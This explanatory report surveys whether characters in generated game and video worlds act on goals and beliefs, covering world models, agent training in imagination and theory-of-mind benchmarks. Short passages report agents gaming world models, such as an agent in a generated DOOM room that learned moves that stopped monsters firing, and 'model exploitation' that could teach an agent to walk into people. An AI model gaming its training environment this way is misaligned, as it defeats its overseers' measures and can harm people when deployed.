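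Action accuracy is the share of cases in which a player's character carries out a command and does nothing extra. For selection accuracy, one character has to jump while all the others stay idle. This score depends heavily on the handles. Without them, it is 15 percent in Hikou no Mizu, below the 25 percent expected from picking one jumper at random. Street Fighter's perfect score rests on only six cases. Picture quality hardly changes without the handles, so a viewer judging by looks alone wouldn't notice that the model was no longer matching actions to the right characters.

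Joint reactivity is the score that measures how the non-player fighters respond. It uses 30 cases per game, three for each rule and three with the instruction to do nothing. The time of the trigger comes from the log of the real game. The generated fighter passes if he does nothing deliberate before the trigger and begins the prescribed response after it. ReactiveGWM passes 23 of the 30 cases (76.7 percent) in Hikou no Mizu, where the real footage passes practically all of them, and about 27 in Street Fighter.

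The fighters' waiting is informative because they have the rule from the first frame and would fail if the word "jump" were enough to make them jump. But the judges don't check whether the trigger happened in the generated clip, and the fighter doesn't need to dodge anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in one of their own illustrations the jump is visible but the shuriken isn't clearly recognizable. A stricter test would start two runs from the same frame with the same rule, let the player throw in only one, and count how often the fighter jumps in the run without a throw.

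The version without rules could pass by luck or because the right behaviour was to do nothing. Only three of the 30 cases call for doing nothing, so they account for at most 10 percentage points of its 13 to 18 percent pass rate. Networks may still be able to learn reactions from video without text. The training clips here followed nine different rules, and without the text the network can't determine which one applies. That problem doesn't arise with an imp in DOOM, which always follows the same rules.

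Wang and colleagues also looked at attention inside the network. At one layer in particular, a fighter's patches matched his own text more often than anyone else's, and this advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers left the handles out of the first frame. The evidence for the timing is much weaker. When the trigger occurred, attention to the "then" part of the rule rose by 0.04 percentage points per word fragment, but the lower end of the uncertainty range was close to zero and the rise didn't last.

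Like a DOOM monster, a ReactiveGWM fighter follows a rule that maps situations to actions, but the fighter's rule is a sentence that the network has to interpret. The user chooses the action by writing the sentence, and the network determines when the fighter performs it. If the network bases that timing on the picture, a small decision is made inside the video model. It is hard to call the decision the fighter's own, since the same fighter can start the next round with a different sentence and a different personality. All the fighters are also shown from one shared viewpoint, and none of the rules tests what a fighter believes, because none requires him to act on less than the camera shows.

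### Every move in words

Incantation leaves less for the network to decide. It generates boss fights from the game Elden Ring, and four times a second it receives a sentence with a separate slot for each character's action, along the lines of "Player performs [action]" and "Boss performs [action]". The sentence affects only the frame being generated, not the first frame of the fight or the last 1.75 seconds, which the network can also draw on.

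The training data came from 45 hours of fights against two bosses, Margit and the Crucible Knight, with every action copied from the game's memory. The game's program chose the bosses' actions in those recordings, but in Incantation people choose them at a keyboard, and software turns the key presses into text instructions. ReactiveGWM gives a fighter one sentence and lets the network decide when to act on it. An Incantation boss gets a new instruction every quarter of a second, so the network doesn't have to decide when the boss acts.

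Zhu and colleagues tested whether it matters that the instructions are in words by training a second version in which every action is a number from a fixed list. People who didn't know which version had made a clip judged whether it matched the command. On common actions from the training data, the version with words scored 95 percent and the version with numbers scored 89 percent. When a boss had to perform a move that only the other boss had performed in training, the scores were 89 percent with words and 43 percent with numbers. On slightly altered commands, such as "dual light blade throw" in place of "double light blade throw", the version with words scored 90 percent over 40 trials. The version with numbers scored zero by design, because a phrase that isn't on the list has no number.

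Margit can thus swing the Crucible Knight's tail, which he never did in any recording. The network has evidently learned something about the move that doesn't depend on who performs it. Margit performs whatever action the slot contains, and nothing in his character prevents it. The system also controlled three characters at once, although it had trained only on pairs.

The network still has to work out how two simultaneous moves affect each other, such as whether a blow lands. Ordinary text-driven video generation is not very good at this. Given the same quarter-second action labels, the general video generator Seedance 2.0 matched the commands in 47 percent of clips, while Incantation's real-time version did so in 90 percent. But the choice to strike comes entirely from outside the network. A viewer who saw Margit and COMBAT's Tekken opponent each attack at exactly the right moment could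 not tell from the screen that only Margit had a person at the keyboard.

### When a language model writes the part

In *HelloWorld* (6 August 2026), Ouyang and colleagues wrote that existing world models offered no support for social interaction between users and characters. That changed on 3 September, when Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) presented a world model in which users can address actions to any character while the world runs, including spoken replies. Genie 4's talking characters followed in October.

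A GWM Worlds 2 session begins with a description of the scene, the characters and the laws that hold there, such as gravity. The model then receives a stream of short texts, each with a start and end time and addressed to either one character or the scene. Speech is also a kind of action, and its text contains the line to be spoken. In one example from the training data, a woman in a green coat stops a street sweeper and says "Excuse me". He points ahead, tells her to go straight down, and goes back to sweeping leaves. The question, the pointing and the directions are all entries in the stream, so the model didn't have to infer that she was lost.

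Somebody has to write those entries, and in live play they have to write them quickly. At 24 frames per second, a new frame is due every 42 milliseconds. Runway says that typing is far too slow and that even vision-language models can't react within tens of milliseconds, so its demonstration assigns ready-made sentences to keys. A left click, for example, might mean that the character throws a ball. For a conversation between a player and a non-player character, Runway concedes that the model can need an external harness, which is separate software that tracks the world and writes the character's actions as the scene goes on. The harness would then determine what the character says.

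In another demonstration, an AI agent controls both an adventurer and the castle around him. It makes the adventurer parry and slash, and it makes the torches go out and the masonry crumble. The adventurer seems to be coping with a dangerous building, but the agent chooses the dangers as well as his responses. A film director does the same, and few people would take a hero's narrow escapes as evidence that the hero has a plan.

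Such a system still relies on learned patterns. When the player turns around, the ready-made sentences don't describe the newly visible area, so the model has to invent it from the opening description and the past frames. The behaviour of a passer-by standing there would be based on the training footage until somebody directs an action at him.

Runway has another system that can hold a conversation, Runway Characters, which it already offered in May 2026. It generates a talking character from a single image, but not a world to explore. According to Runway's *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction* (2026), Characters and the company's explorable worlds were then separate models from the same family. Characters takes in audio and a picture of the character, and generates matching lip movements, gaze and gestures while the character speaks and, Runway says elsewhere, while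 it listens.

A developer can have the character consult a product catalogue, open a support ticket or pass the customer on to a human colleague. A model that animates faces can't do any of this, so another component, presumably a language model, has to choose what the character says and does. The timing is consistent with this. Runway's *Our Research* gives 37 milliseconds of computing time per frame, but 1.75 seconds between the end of the user's sentence and the start of the reply. Most of that pause is probably spent preparing the answer. The face has to look attentive throughout the pause, which lasts about 42 frames.

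The face generator could produce a nod during that pause from general patterns in how listeners move, without a language model planning it and without any access to what the user meant. The answer that follows, however, may depend on every word of the question. The user experiences a single person who listened and then replied, but different systems may have produced the nod and the reply.

Genie 4 is harder to analyze. Gemini plans its events, but Google DeepMind has published little about how those plans reach the characters. Hadsell and colleagues come closest to describing a mechanism in a robotics demonstration, where the model Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the scene. If the people in Genie 4 work the same way, the inspector's nod might begin as a caption, but nothing published confirms that captions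 also drive conversations.

The sample prompts suggest that some of a character's behavior is specified in the prompt and some is filled in by the system. In one, two lovers ride a motorcycle out of Hong Kong at dawn, and the text specifies that the driver looks around anxiously. Another contains little more than the information that a show at the Royal Opera House has just finished and that the character is in the audience. Genie 4's learned patterns could determine whether the crowd heads for the cloakroom or stands around discussing the show, or Gemini could expand the prompt into a longer description that specifies this. The user couldn't tell which.

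Several facts that would settle where the choices happen are missing:

- Genie 4 generates its sound natively, but Google DeepMind has not disclosed whether Genie 4 also picks the words or voices a line that Gemini wrote, as GWM Worlds 2 does with the lines it receives.
- It is unknown whether Gemini plans for the scene as a whole or for each character separately, and how often it revises a plan.
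- Nor is it known whether the passengers at the back of the platform have any plan at all before the user walks up to them.

Google DeepMind still counts interaction among several independent agents as an unsolved problem. That is compatible with characters who talk to each other, because a single planner could write both sides of a quarrel between two passengers, as a playwright does. This gets harder when each passenger has to act on their own information and the user keeps interrupting.

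How Google DeepMind divides the work would also affect whether a character played by a language model is a separate being in any sense. If one Gemini model writes all the parts from one account of the scene, the inspector could answer a question about what a passenger whispered at the far end of the platform. To prevent this, the developers would have to keep a separate record of what each character has seen and heard, and Hadsell and colleagues don't mention one.

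## How are AI agents trained inside these worlds, and what part do the people play?

An AI agent can take the user's place in a generated world. The agent chooses an action, the world model generates what happens next, and the agent learns from it. Researchers call this training in imagination, because the agent practises on generated experience instead of in the real environment. It appeals especially to people who build robots, because a half-trained robot can break things and somebody has to reset the room after every attempt.

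### One round of practice

Suppose an agent has to learn to catch the train at the Japanese railway station. One round of practice goes like this:

1. The agent takes in the current state of the scene, and its policy (the learned rule that maps situations to actions) selects a step to the left.
2. The world model takes in that action and generates the next moment, in which the agent has moved and so have the passengers around it.
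3. A reward model, which is also learned, assigns a number to the moment, such as 1 if the agent has boarded the train and 0 otherwise.
4. After a stretch of such steps, a training algorithm changes the policy so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely.

The algorithm tries to maximize the expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*ₙ is the reward *n* steps ahead and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Dreamer 4, an agent for the game Minecraft, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, set γ to 0.997. At Minecraft's 20 actions per second, a reward 11.5 seconds away then counts half as much as an immediate one. Their algorithm compares the outcome of each rollout with the outcome that the agent had predicted. Actions become more likely if the result beat the prediction and less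 likely if it fell short. A penalty also keeps the policy from straying too far from how the people in the training recordings played.

The passengers are involved only at step 2. They affect what the agent learns if they block its way or otherwise change its reward. Step 4 works the same whether or not the model computed a reason for their movements.

### From fireballs to diamonds

Jürgen Schmidhuber described an early version of this approach in 1990. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), his 2018 work with David Ha was the first to make it work at scale on images. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), they used an encoder that compressed each frame, a recurrent network that predicted the next compressed frame, and a small controller that chose the actions. In one test, the agent trained entirely in a generated DOOM room, where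 it learned to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters, and it could then dodge them in the real game.

At first, however, the agent learned to cheat. The longer version of the paper, *World Models* (unrelated to the 2026 survey with that title), describes an agent that found a flaw in the generated monsters' behaviour by trial and error: if it moved in a certain way, they sometimes never fired. This didn't work on the real monsters. Ha and Schmidhuber made the generated room noisier and less predictable, which made such flaws harder to exploit.

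The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and others developed, merge the encoder and the predictor into one model. The third version, DreamerV3, keeps a running memory *h* and a set of discrete variables *z* for whatever the memory leaves uncertain:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁)

*z*ₜ drawn from *p*(*z*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

where *a* is the agent's action. With one fixed group of settings it learned more than 150 tasks, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents it as the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch.

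Dreamer 4 never played the real game during training, whereas DreamerV3 had to play it to gather data. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then let the agent practise only in the model. It found diamonds in 0.7 percent of 1,000 one-hour test games. The rate is low, but experienced human players need around 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find a diamond, and no earlier agent had found one by learning from recordings alone. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), since updated to include Dreamer 4, explains that Dreamer 4's world model is slower to run than its predecessors but accurate enough for the agent to do without practice in the real game.

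DIAMOND, which Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, uses a diffusion model that generates the frames themselves. Its agent plays a real Atari game, the world model learns from the recordings, the agent practises in the world model, and the cycle repeats. The agent gets about two hours of real play per game. Alonso and colleagues reported an average score of 1.46 over 26 games, where 0 is random play and 1 is human play, which was then the best result for an agent trained entirely in a world model. A few games raise the average, which drops to 0.64 when the top and bottom quarters of the results are excluded.

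One of those games is Boxing, in which the agent fights a single opponent. DIAMOND's agent scored 86.9 points against 12.1 for a human. That is 7.2 on the normalized scale, nearly a fifth of the total used to calculate the 1.46 average. The agent trained only against a generated opponent, yet it could beat the real one. The world model had evidently captured the opponent's behavior well enough for the agent to learn this. Since the real opponent is a short program from around 1980, this doesn't require the model to compute very much.

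### An opponent without a picture

Dreamer's agents, unlike DIAMOND's, learn from latents rather than pixels. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains this for DreamerV3, and the same is true of Dreamer 4. Hafner and colleagues turned some of Dreamer 4's practice runs into pictures, but only for people to look at. When a zombie attacks during practice, there may never be a picture of it, only numbers that the decoder could turn into one.

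It would be odd to call such a zombie only an appearance, because its appearance is never computed. Still, it differs less than it might seem from a zombie drawn on screen. Dreamer 4's latents are a kind of compressed picture, because they come from a network that learned to compress and reconstruct video frames. GameNGen also predicts latents, and it decodes them because a human player needs something to look at. Its prediction of a monster could be the same without the decoding. DreamerV3's latents carry somewhat more, because the model also has to predict the reward and whether the game continues. Its training therefore favors latents that record when a zombie is about to kill the player, even if the picture hardly shows it.

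In Boxing, DreamerV3 scored 78.0 and DIAMOND scored 86.9, each with two hours of real play. DreamerV3's opponent existed only as latents during training, but it was good enough to practise on. The two systems differ in too many other ways for the gap in scores to show how much training on pictures helps.

Agents also differ in what they can find out about other characters. Dreamer 4's policy is part of the same transformer as the world model and can use the model's internal activity. If the network has computed that a zombie is about to turn left, the policy can use this before the turn appears in any frame. An agent in a Genie world receives finished frames, so it can learn what the model has computed about a passer-by's intentions only from the passer-by's visible behaviour.

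In Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues blocked the rest of the transformer from reading the part that represents the agent's task, so the zombie can respond to what the agent does but not to what the agent is trying to do. The network contains both an agent and a world, but the agent controls the player character, and nobody deliberately gave the zombie a policy of its own.

### What SIMA and the robots practised

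Google DeepMind's SIMA is the main example of an agent that has trained in a Genie world. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes the second version, which is built on a small Gemini model. The agent receives the screen image at 720p and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, like a human player. When it practices inside Genie 3, a second Gemini model sets tasks and a third scores the video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA then trains on its own scored attempts.

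The SIMA Team trained SIMA in generated urban scenes and tested it in natural ones. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. Practice in one kind of generated scene therefore helped in another, which is promising for this way of training. But the tasks mainly involved navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a candy shop or walking to a red mushroom. None of the published examples requires SIMA to deal with a person. If there were people in the streets, SIMA could treat them as obstacles.

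If a task did involve people, SIMA might have to persuade the shopkeeper to open the back room. The Gemini scorer receives only the video, so SIMA would earn the same score for persuading the shopkeeper as for asking one who opens the door for anybody.

(The team used the same method in ASKA, an ordinary video game about running a Viking village. SIMA went from succeeding at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks to succeeding at all of them. Although the game has villagers who work for the player, the examples are about berries, sticks, campfires and menus.)

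Hadsell and colleagues list training agents like SIMA among the future applications of Genie 4. Their robotics demonstration with Gemini 4 Argon is an early experiment. They don't report that any robot has learned a skill this way, and their description doesn't mention any people in the scene.

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that training in a generated world carries over to real robots, in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*. They recorded a two-armed robot for about six hours per task and trained a small video model on the recordings. The model can run for more than ten minutes on a single consumer graphics card. A human operator then controlled the generated robot to record 100 demonstrations per task, and four kinds of policy learned to imitate them. For comparison, the same kinds of policy learned from 100 demonstrations per task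 on the real robot. The table gives average scores for three of the four.

| Policy | Average score, generated data | Average score, real data |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

The researchers call the results comparable. That seems fair for Diffusion Policy and ACT, with only ten real trials for each combination of task and training data. It is generous for π0.5, which lost almost 16 points. The tasks involved mugs, ropes, blocks and small loose pieces on a table. A person operated the robot from outside the generated scene, but no person appeared in it, so we can't tell from the study whether a robot could learn to hand somebody a mug in this way.

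The other characters in these experiments are mostly video-game monsters and opponents, and agents have interacted less with anyone else in the more realistic worlds.

### When somebody else has a keyboard

There is a straightforward way to put a real decision-maker into a generated world, which is to let a second player in. Solaris, by Savva, Michel and colleagues (2026), generates Minecraft from two players' viewpoints at once. It draws each new pair of frames from

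*p*(both players' next frames | both players' earlier frames, both players' actions)

Scripted bots supplied the actions in Solaris's training data, building houses, mining and fighting each other over 12.64 million frames. When the first player looks at the second, Solaris generates the second player's body and moves it according to that player's key presses.

ActionParty, by Pondaven, Wu and colleagues (2026), handles up to seven players in one shared picture, across 46 two-dimensional games. To keep the players' commands apart, it gives each character a small token, and a mask lets the token read only that character's commands. The token holds the character's coordinates but nothing about what the character wants. Characters moved as instructed in 78 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for the best alternative, which described the actions in text. In a smaller test with two players,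 removing the mask on commands cut accuracy from 87 to 5 percent.

Suppose the second player in Solaris runs away from a fight. The model has to generate the turn, keep the armour the same and determine whether the last blow landed. It doesn't have to predict that the player would run, because it receives that as an input. Whoever pressed the key made the decision, and any reason for it is in that person or program. If an experimenter replaced a skilled player with a program that pressed keys at random, the character would wander aimlessly even though the model hadn't changed. In this sense an agent drives the character, though the video model only draws it.

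A single-player model doesn't have this help. Write *a*₁ for the player's action and *a*₂ for the other character's, and suppose they act at the same moment. The model then has to match

*p*(next frame | past, *a*₁) = Σ *p*(*a*₂ | past) · *p*(next frame | past, *a*₁, *a*₂)

with the sum running over everything the other character might do. The second factor describes what the actions lead to, and Solaris needs only that one. The first factor gives the probability of each action by the other character, which is formally a policy. GameNGen has to get the whole sum right for an imp, although nothing forces its network to compute the two factors separately. The policy in the formula also depends on what the model has seen, which may not be what the character has seen. Whether a good enough version of that first factor would amount to a mind is a separate argument.

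In ReactiveGWM, Wang and colleagues' fighting-game model, the user decides at the start of each run whether a given fighter follows outside commands or a written rule.

Solaris also shows that a world model can lose track of where an outside agent's body is. In one test, one player turns away and back while the other keeps watching. The other player correctly leaves the first player's view and returns in 62.5 percent of cases. When both turn away, so that neither can see the other, this drops to 37.5 percent. The model's window covers only 24 frames, or 1.2 seconds. After that, a human player would still remember where she was going, but the model might have put her somewhere else.

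Savva and colleagues suggest that their system could later be used to develop policies for several agents, and Pondaven and colleagues tested control, not learning. If two agents learned in such a world, each would face another agent that has goals and adapts during training, which a generated crowd might not provide.

### Good enough for the task

In the systems described here, training agents in a generated crowd does little directly to make the crowd more like real people. When Dreamer 4 practises, training changes the parts that choose actions and estimate future rewards but leaves the rest of the transformer as it was. DIAMOND's world model does keep learning, but from prediction errors on recorded frames, so the agent's success or failure does not affect the model's training loss.

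As DIAMOND's boxer improves, it gets into positions against the real opponent that a beginner never reaches. The world model then trains on recordings of those positions and can correct its predictions. Dreamer 4 trains on a fixed set of recordings, so it cannot correct wrong predictions of a character's reactions in this way.

The agent is rewarded for finding the world model's mistakes when they work in its favour. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this model exploitation, and *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions it as a risk when agents learn in generated games. If the generated passengers at the station always stepped aside, the agent would learn to walk straight at them. This would help it catch more trains in training, but it would knock people over in a real station.

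Hafner and colleagues guarded against a related problem, overly optimistic predictions. They selected half of their training footage because the player accomplished a task in it, but they trained the world's predictions only on the other, unselected half. Predictions about people could be skewed in a similar way. A model that had mostly seen helpful strangers might generate a station full of them.

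Even without such mistakes, a world model needs to be only "sufficiently accurate for its purpose", as *World Models* puts it. An agent trying to catch a train has to know roughly where the passengers will be in the next second or two, but why they are going there matters little. Some training methods, called value-aware, build in this standard by scoring predictions on whether they lead to good decisions instead of on how well they fit the recordings. A model trained this way could ignore both the passengers' faces and their motives unless these affected what the agent should do.

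Alonso and colleagues point out that a distant pedestrian may change what a self-driving car should do. An ordinary picture loss gives such a small figure little weight, but a value-aware loss could give it a lot.

Some tasks do reward better predictions of other agents. Wong (2026), in *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, tested a modified Dreamer on a game of tag. The model kept separate predictions for futures that rule each other out, such as a pursuer going left or right around an obstacle. The score improved by 4.5 percent and varied 28 percent less between games. This modest gain came from treating uncertainty more carefully and didn't require a model of what the pursuer believes. An agent that had to bargain with a shopkeeper, or notice that someone was lying, would probably need much more from the world model. If developers start training agents on such tasks, they will have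 a stronger reason to generate people whose actions follow from goals.

### How many people would a training run generate?

Training could involve far more characters than people playing for fun would ever meet. The following is an illustration with invented inputs, not an estimate of any real training run:

character-minutes = parallel rollouts × minutes × people per scene

Take 1,000 rollouts that run at normal speed for one day, or 1,440 minutes, restarting whenever a session ends.

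| People per scene | Character-minutes in a day | The same in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 million | 2.7 |
| 10 | 14.4 million | 27 |
| 100 | 144 million | 274 |

The hardware requirement is realistic. Dreamer 4's world model runs at 21 frames per second on a single H100, a data-centre chip, so 1,000 copies would need very roughly 1,000 chips. Hafner and colleagues trained their models on 256 to 1,024 chips of another type. They note that models like Genie 3 often need many chips to generate one scene in real time, so 1,000 copies of such a model would need considerably more.

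With ten people per scene and sessions of three minutes, the day's 27 years would be divided among 4.8 million characters, none of whom lasted beyond one session. Many might be near-copies, because rollouts can start from the same moment.

These totals count every figure in a scene, whether or not it has a mind. If only the person the agent talks to were computed as an agent, the total would fall from 27 years to 2.7, and if nobody were, it would fall to zero. Adding people also doesn't add computation in the usual designs. A transformer with a fixed number of patches per frame does about the same amount of arithmetic for an empty platform as for a full one, so a hundred passengers must share the computation that could have gone to one.

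## Do the characters act on beliefs and goals of their own?

Watching the characters is a poor way to find out which of them, if any, the model computes as agents, because people see intentions almost everywhere. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a stop-motion film of about two and a half minutes in which two cardboard triangles and a cardboard disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened, and 33 described living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds. In a typical account, two men fight over a woman. The other student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, but even she called the large triangle "he" by the end.

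The students may have been partly right, since Heider and Simmel presumably arranged the movements to look like a fight and a chase. But another 44 students watched the film backwards, which gave it a plot nobody had designed, and all but two still described human actions. Heider and Simmel did encourage this a little by asking what kind of person the large triangle was. The figures in a Genie 4 world have faces, clothes and voices, so viewers will probably see intentions in them even more easily, whatever the model computes.

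### A missed basketball shot

OpenAI made a judgement of this kind when it released Sora 2 in September 2025, writing in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that the model's errors often look like "mistakes of the internal agent that Sora 2 is implicitly modeling". For example, when a basketball player misses a shot in Sora 2, the ball rebounds off the backboard. In earlier generators, it might jump into the hoop anyway because the user had asked for a successful shot. In an interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, calls the ball jumping into the hoop a model failure and the missed shot an agent failure. He thinks that such agents emerge mostly from training at a larger scale.

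Neither source reports measurements or examines the network's internals. The observation still has some value, because a model that lets a player miss isn't simply drawing whatever the user asked for. But recorded basketball includes many missed shots, so a model can learn how often and in what ways players miss without computing any player as an agent trying to score.

What happens around the miss might be evidence that the player has an aim, for example if he misses more often when a defender is in front of him and then goes after the rebound. Real footage contains those patterns too, so even this evidence would be modest. It is also harder to collect now, because OpenAI lists the Sora product as unavailable since 26 April 2026. Cases where the character's information differs from what the picture shows are more telling.

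### The man and the empty box

Psychologists use a test of this kind, the false-belief test, with children. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) credits it to Wimmer and Perner in 1983 and Baron-Cohen and colleagues in 1985. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is gone, Anne moves it to a box. A child who expects Sally to look in the basket has separated Sally's belief from their own knowledge.

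Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MindWorldBench*, applied the idea to generated video. In their example, a man believes that an object is in a box that the viewer can see is empty. To illustrate the test, suppose the viewer can see into two boxes, but the man standing behind them cannot. The left box is empty, and his keys are in the right one. A video generator receives this picture twice, with a different prompt each time. In both prompts the man wants his keys, but in one he believes they are in the left box, and in the other he believes they are in the right box. Neither prompt mentions opening anything.

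| What determines the action | He believes "left" | He believes "right" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man's belief | opens left | opens right | both correct |
| Where the keys really are | opens right | opens right | one correct |
| Chance | either | either | both correct in a quarter of pairs |
| Nothing, he stands still | no action | no action | neither correct |

The pair is much more informative than either prompt alone. A man who opens the right-hand box when he believes "right" could be acting on his belief or on the generator's view of the keys. Formally, the question is whether his action follows

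*p*(action | what the man believes and wants)

or

*p*(action | everything in the picture)

Any generator that ignores the sentence about the man's belief has an expected accuracy of at most 50 percent over the pair of prompts. In its videos, the man opens the left box with some probability *q* and the right box with some probability *r*, and these are the same for both prompts. Since the left box is correct for one prompt and the right box for the other, the expected accuracy is (*q* + *r*)/2, and *q* + *r* is at most 1.

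### What eleven generators did

MindWorldBench contains 744 prompts over 372 images and pairs the same image with different mental states. Li and colleagues selected the prompts from more than 2,000 candidates. Some prompts concern a character's beliefs, and others concern what a character wants or has failed to notice. The prompts contain no action words, so the generator has to infer the behaviour. Eleven image-to-video generators produced clips of five to eight seconds.

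Gemini 3.1 Pro classified each clip by whether the character performed one of two candidate actions or something else. Intention accuracy is the share of all prompts for which the action fitted the character's mental state. A separate score, world-state maintenance, measures whether the scene stays consistent with the facts after the action. A clip fails this measure if, for example, the man opens the empty box and finds his keys in it.

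| Generator | Intention accuracy | World-state maintenance | Visual quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 59.5% | 61.4% | 3.8 |
| Kling V3 | 47.2% | 66.3% | 4.1 |
| Wan 2.6 | 39.0% | 59.9% | 4.2 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 29.3% | 52.9% | 4.3 |
| Wan 2.2 | 28.7% | 54.0% | 4.4 |
| CogVideoX | 27.7% | 54.2% | 3.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 23.0% | 68.3% | 4.4 |
| LongCat-Video | 22.2% | 65.1% | 4.4 |
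| Runway Gen-4 | 18.6% | 49.4% | 4.0 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 13.0% | 32.5% | 3.8 |
| LTX-2.3 | 11.9% | 58.7% | 4.3 |

Good pictures don't guarantee fitting behaviour. Veo 3.1 has the highest intention accuracy but ties for the lowest visual quality, while LTX-2.3 looks better and has the lowest intention accuracy.

Veo is also the only generator above the 50 percent ceiling. If the two prompts in a pair call for different actions, as in the example with the keys, the description of the mental state must have influenced what Veo's characters did. The other ten totals don't show this influence, but they don't rule it out, because a character who does nothing relevant counts as wrong. Li and colleagues point out that a missing action doesn't prove missing reasoning. The man may know where he is going, but the clip may end before he sets off.

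They call the main failure they identified "omniscient bias". The generator has information about the whole scene, including where the keys are, and the man goes straight to them even though he is supposed to believe they are somewhere else. The generator quite plausibly learned this from footage, in which people usually reach for things where they actually are.

It is less clear how much of the failure omniscient bias explains. Li and colleagues don't report how many clips failed this way. In pairs like the one with the keys, a generator whose characters always went to the real location would score 50 percent, so LTX-2.3's 11.9 percent can't come mainly from that mistake. The bias should also make beliefs much harder than desires, since acting on a desire doesn't usually require ignoring anything in the picture. Yet Veo scored almost as well on belief (58.3 percent) as on desire (61.6 percent),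 which suggests that most of its failures have a more general cause.

The results for complete pairs would help here, but they don't agree with the main table. Li and colleagues report that Wan 2.6 got both prompts right in 51.1 percent of pairs, which would require an overall accuracy of at least 51.1 percent. Its accuracy in the main table is 39.0 percent. Their breakdown of actions and world states also conflicts with the table. They classify 45.6 percent of Veo's clips as having the right world state but the wrong action, so at most 54.4 percent can have the right action, compared with 59.5 percent in the table. These figures may come from a subset of the prompts, but Li and colleagues don't describe one, so the main table is the safer source.

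The judge seems reasonably reliable. On 100 clips, its verdict on the action matched the majority of ten human experts 92 percent of the time. That error rate is too small to explain the gap between Veo and LTX-2.3, but Seedance, Wan 2.2 and CogVideoX are within two points of each other, so their order means little.

### The sentence that carries the belief

A child watching Sally has to work out what Sally believes from her having been out of the room, whereas MindWorldBench gives the generator the mental state in words. If those words include "left box", the network might produce the correct reach just from a learned link between naming a box and reaching for it, without keeping track of what the man had seen.

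Veo's lead is also hard to interpret because a language model may have contributed to it. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested the earlier Veo 3 on mazes, Sudokus and other visual tasks. They note that Google's interface has a language model rewrite each prompt before the video generator receives it. For some tasks, such as Sudoku, they think the solution probably comes from the language model. For mazes, they found that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the key tasks from the picture alone.

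Li and colleagues report no such check for MindWorldBench, and language models would probably do well on the benchmark. They now often pass short versions of the Sally–Anne test, according to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, although they do worse than people on harder tests and some of their success has proved brittle. Li and colleagues kept action words out of their prompts, but a prompt rewriter could add them, turning "he believes his keys are in the left box" into "he walks over to the left box and opens it". The video generator would then only have to follow an instruction.

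Veo's 59.5 percent shows that the whole system can often turn a stated mental state into suitable behaviour, but a prompt rewriter may have done this rather than the part that generates the man's body. An experimenter could test this by running an open generator on the same prompts with and without a rewriter.

### Helping, pointing and queuing

*SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of social behaviour. It started from thirty classic psychology experiments but used fifteen in its main test, because current generators make clips of only five to ten seconds. Each experiment had three levels of difficulty with three prompts per level, for a total of 135 prompts.

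The prompts describe a situation and leave out the expected response. In one, a woman keeps reaching for a pen under a table and can't get to it, while a boy stands nearby watching. The boy should help her. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered five yes-or-no questions about each clip:

- Does the clip contain the social behaviour that the experiment is about?
- Are the people, objects and setting the ones in the prompt?
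- Do the characters behave in a way that makes social and causal sense?
- Are the important cues, such as gaze and gestures, visible?
- Is the video stable and physically plausible?

A clip's score is the share of these questions answered yes. The table shows the average score across the experiments in each of the six dimensions that the main test covers. The overall scores come from Peng and colleagues.

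| Generator | Goals | Joint attention | Coordination | Emotion and helping | Norms and spacing | Strategy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 Pro | 77% | 77% | 86% | 85% | 74% | 84% | 79.6% |
| Veo 3.1 | 74% | 78% | 75% | 78% | 68% | 53% | 72.4% |
| Hailuo 02 | 53% | 55% | 43% | 68% | 61% | 42% | 56.4% |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 47% | 49% | 54% | 61% | 54% | 42% | 52.2% |
| Wan 2.2 | 50% | 48% | 56% | 57% | 36% | 33% | 48.3% |
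| LongCat-Video | 29% | 44% | 46% | 47% | 25% | 40% | 39.2% |
| HunyuanVideo | 24% | 39% | 27% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 30.8% |
| LTX-1.0 | 24% | 27% | 29% | 29% | 31% | 18% | 27.6% |

Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 both scored 100 percent on empathic concern, where somebody is in distress and another person might respond. On instrumental helping, as in the pen example, they scored only 62 and 49 percent. Comforting a crying person may be more common in footage than fetching a stranger's pen.

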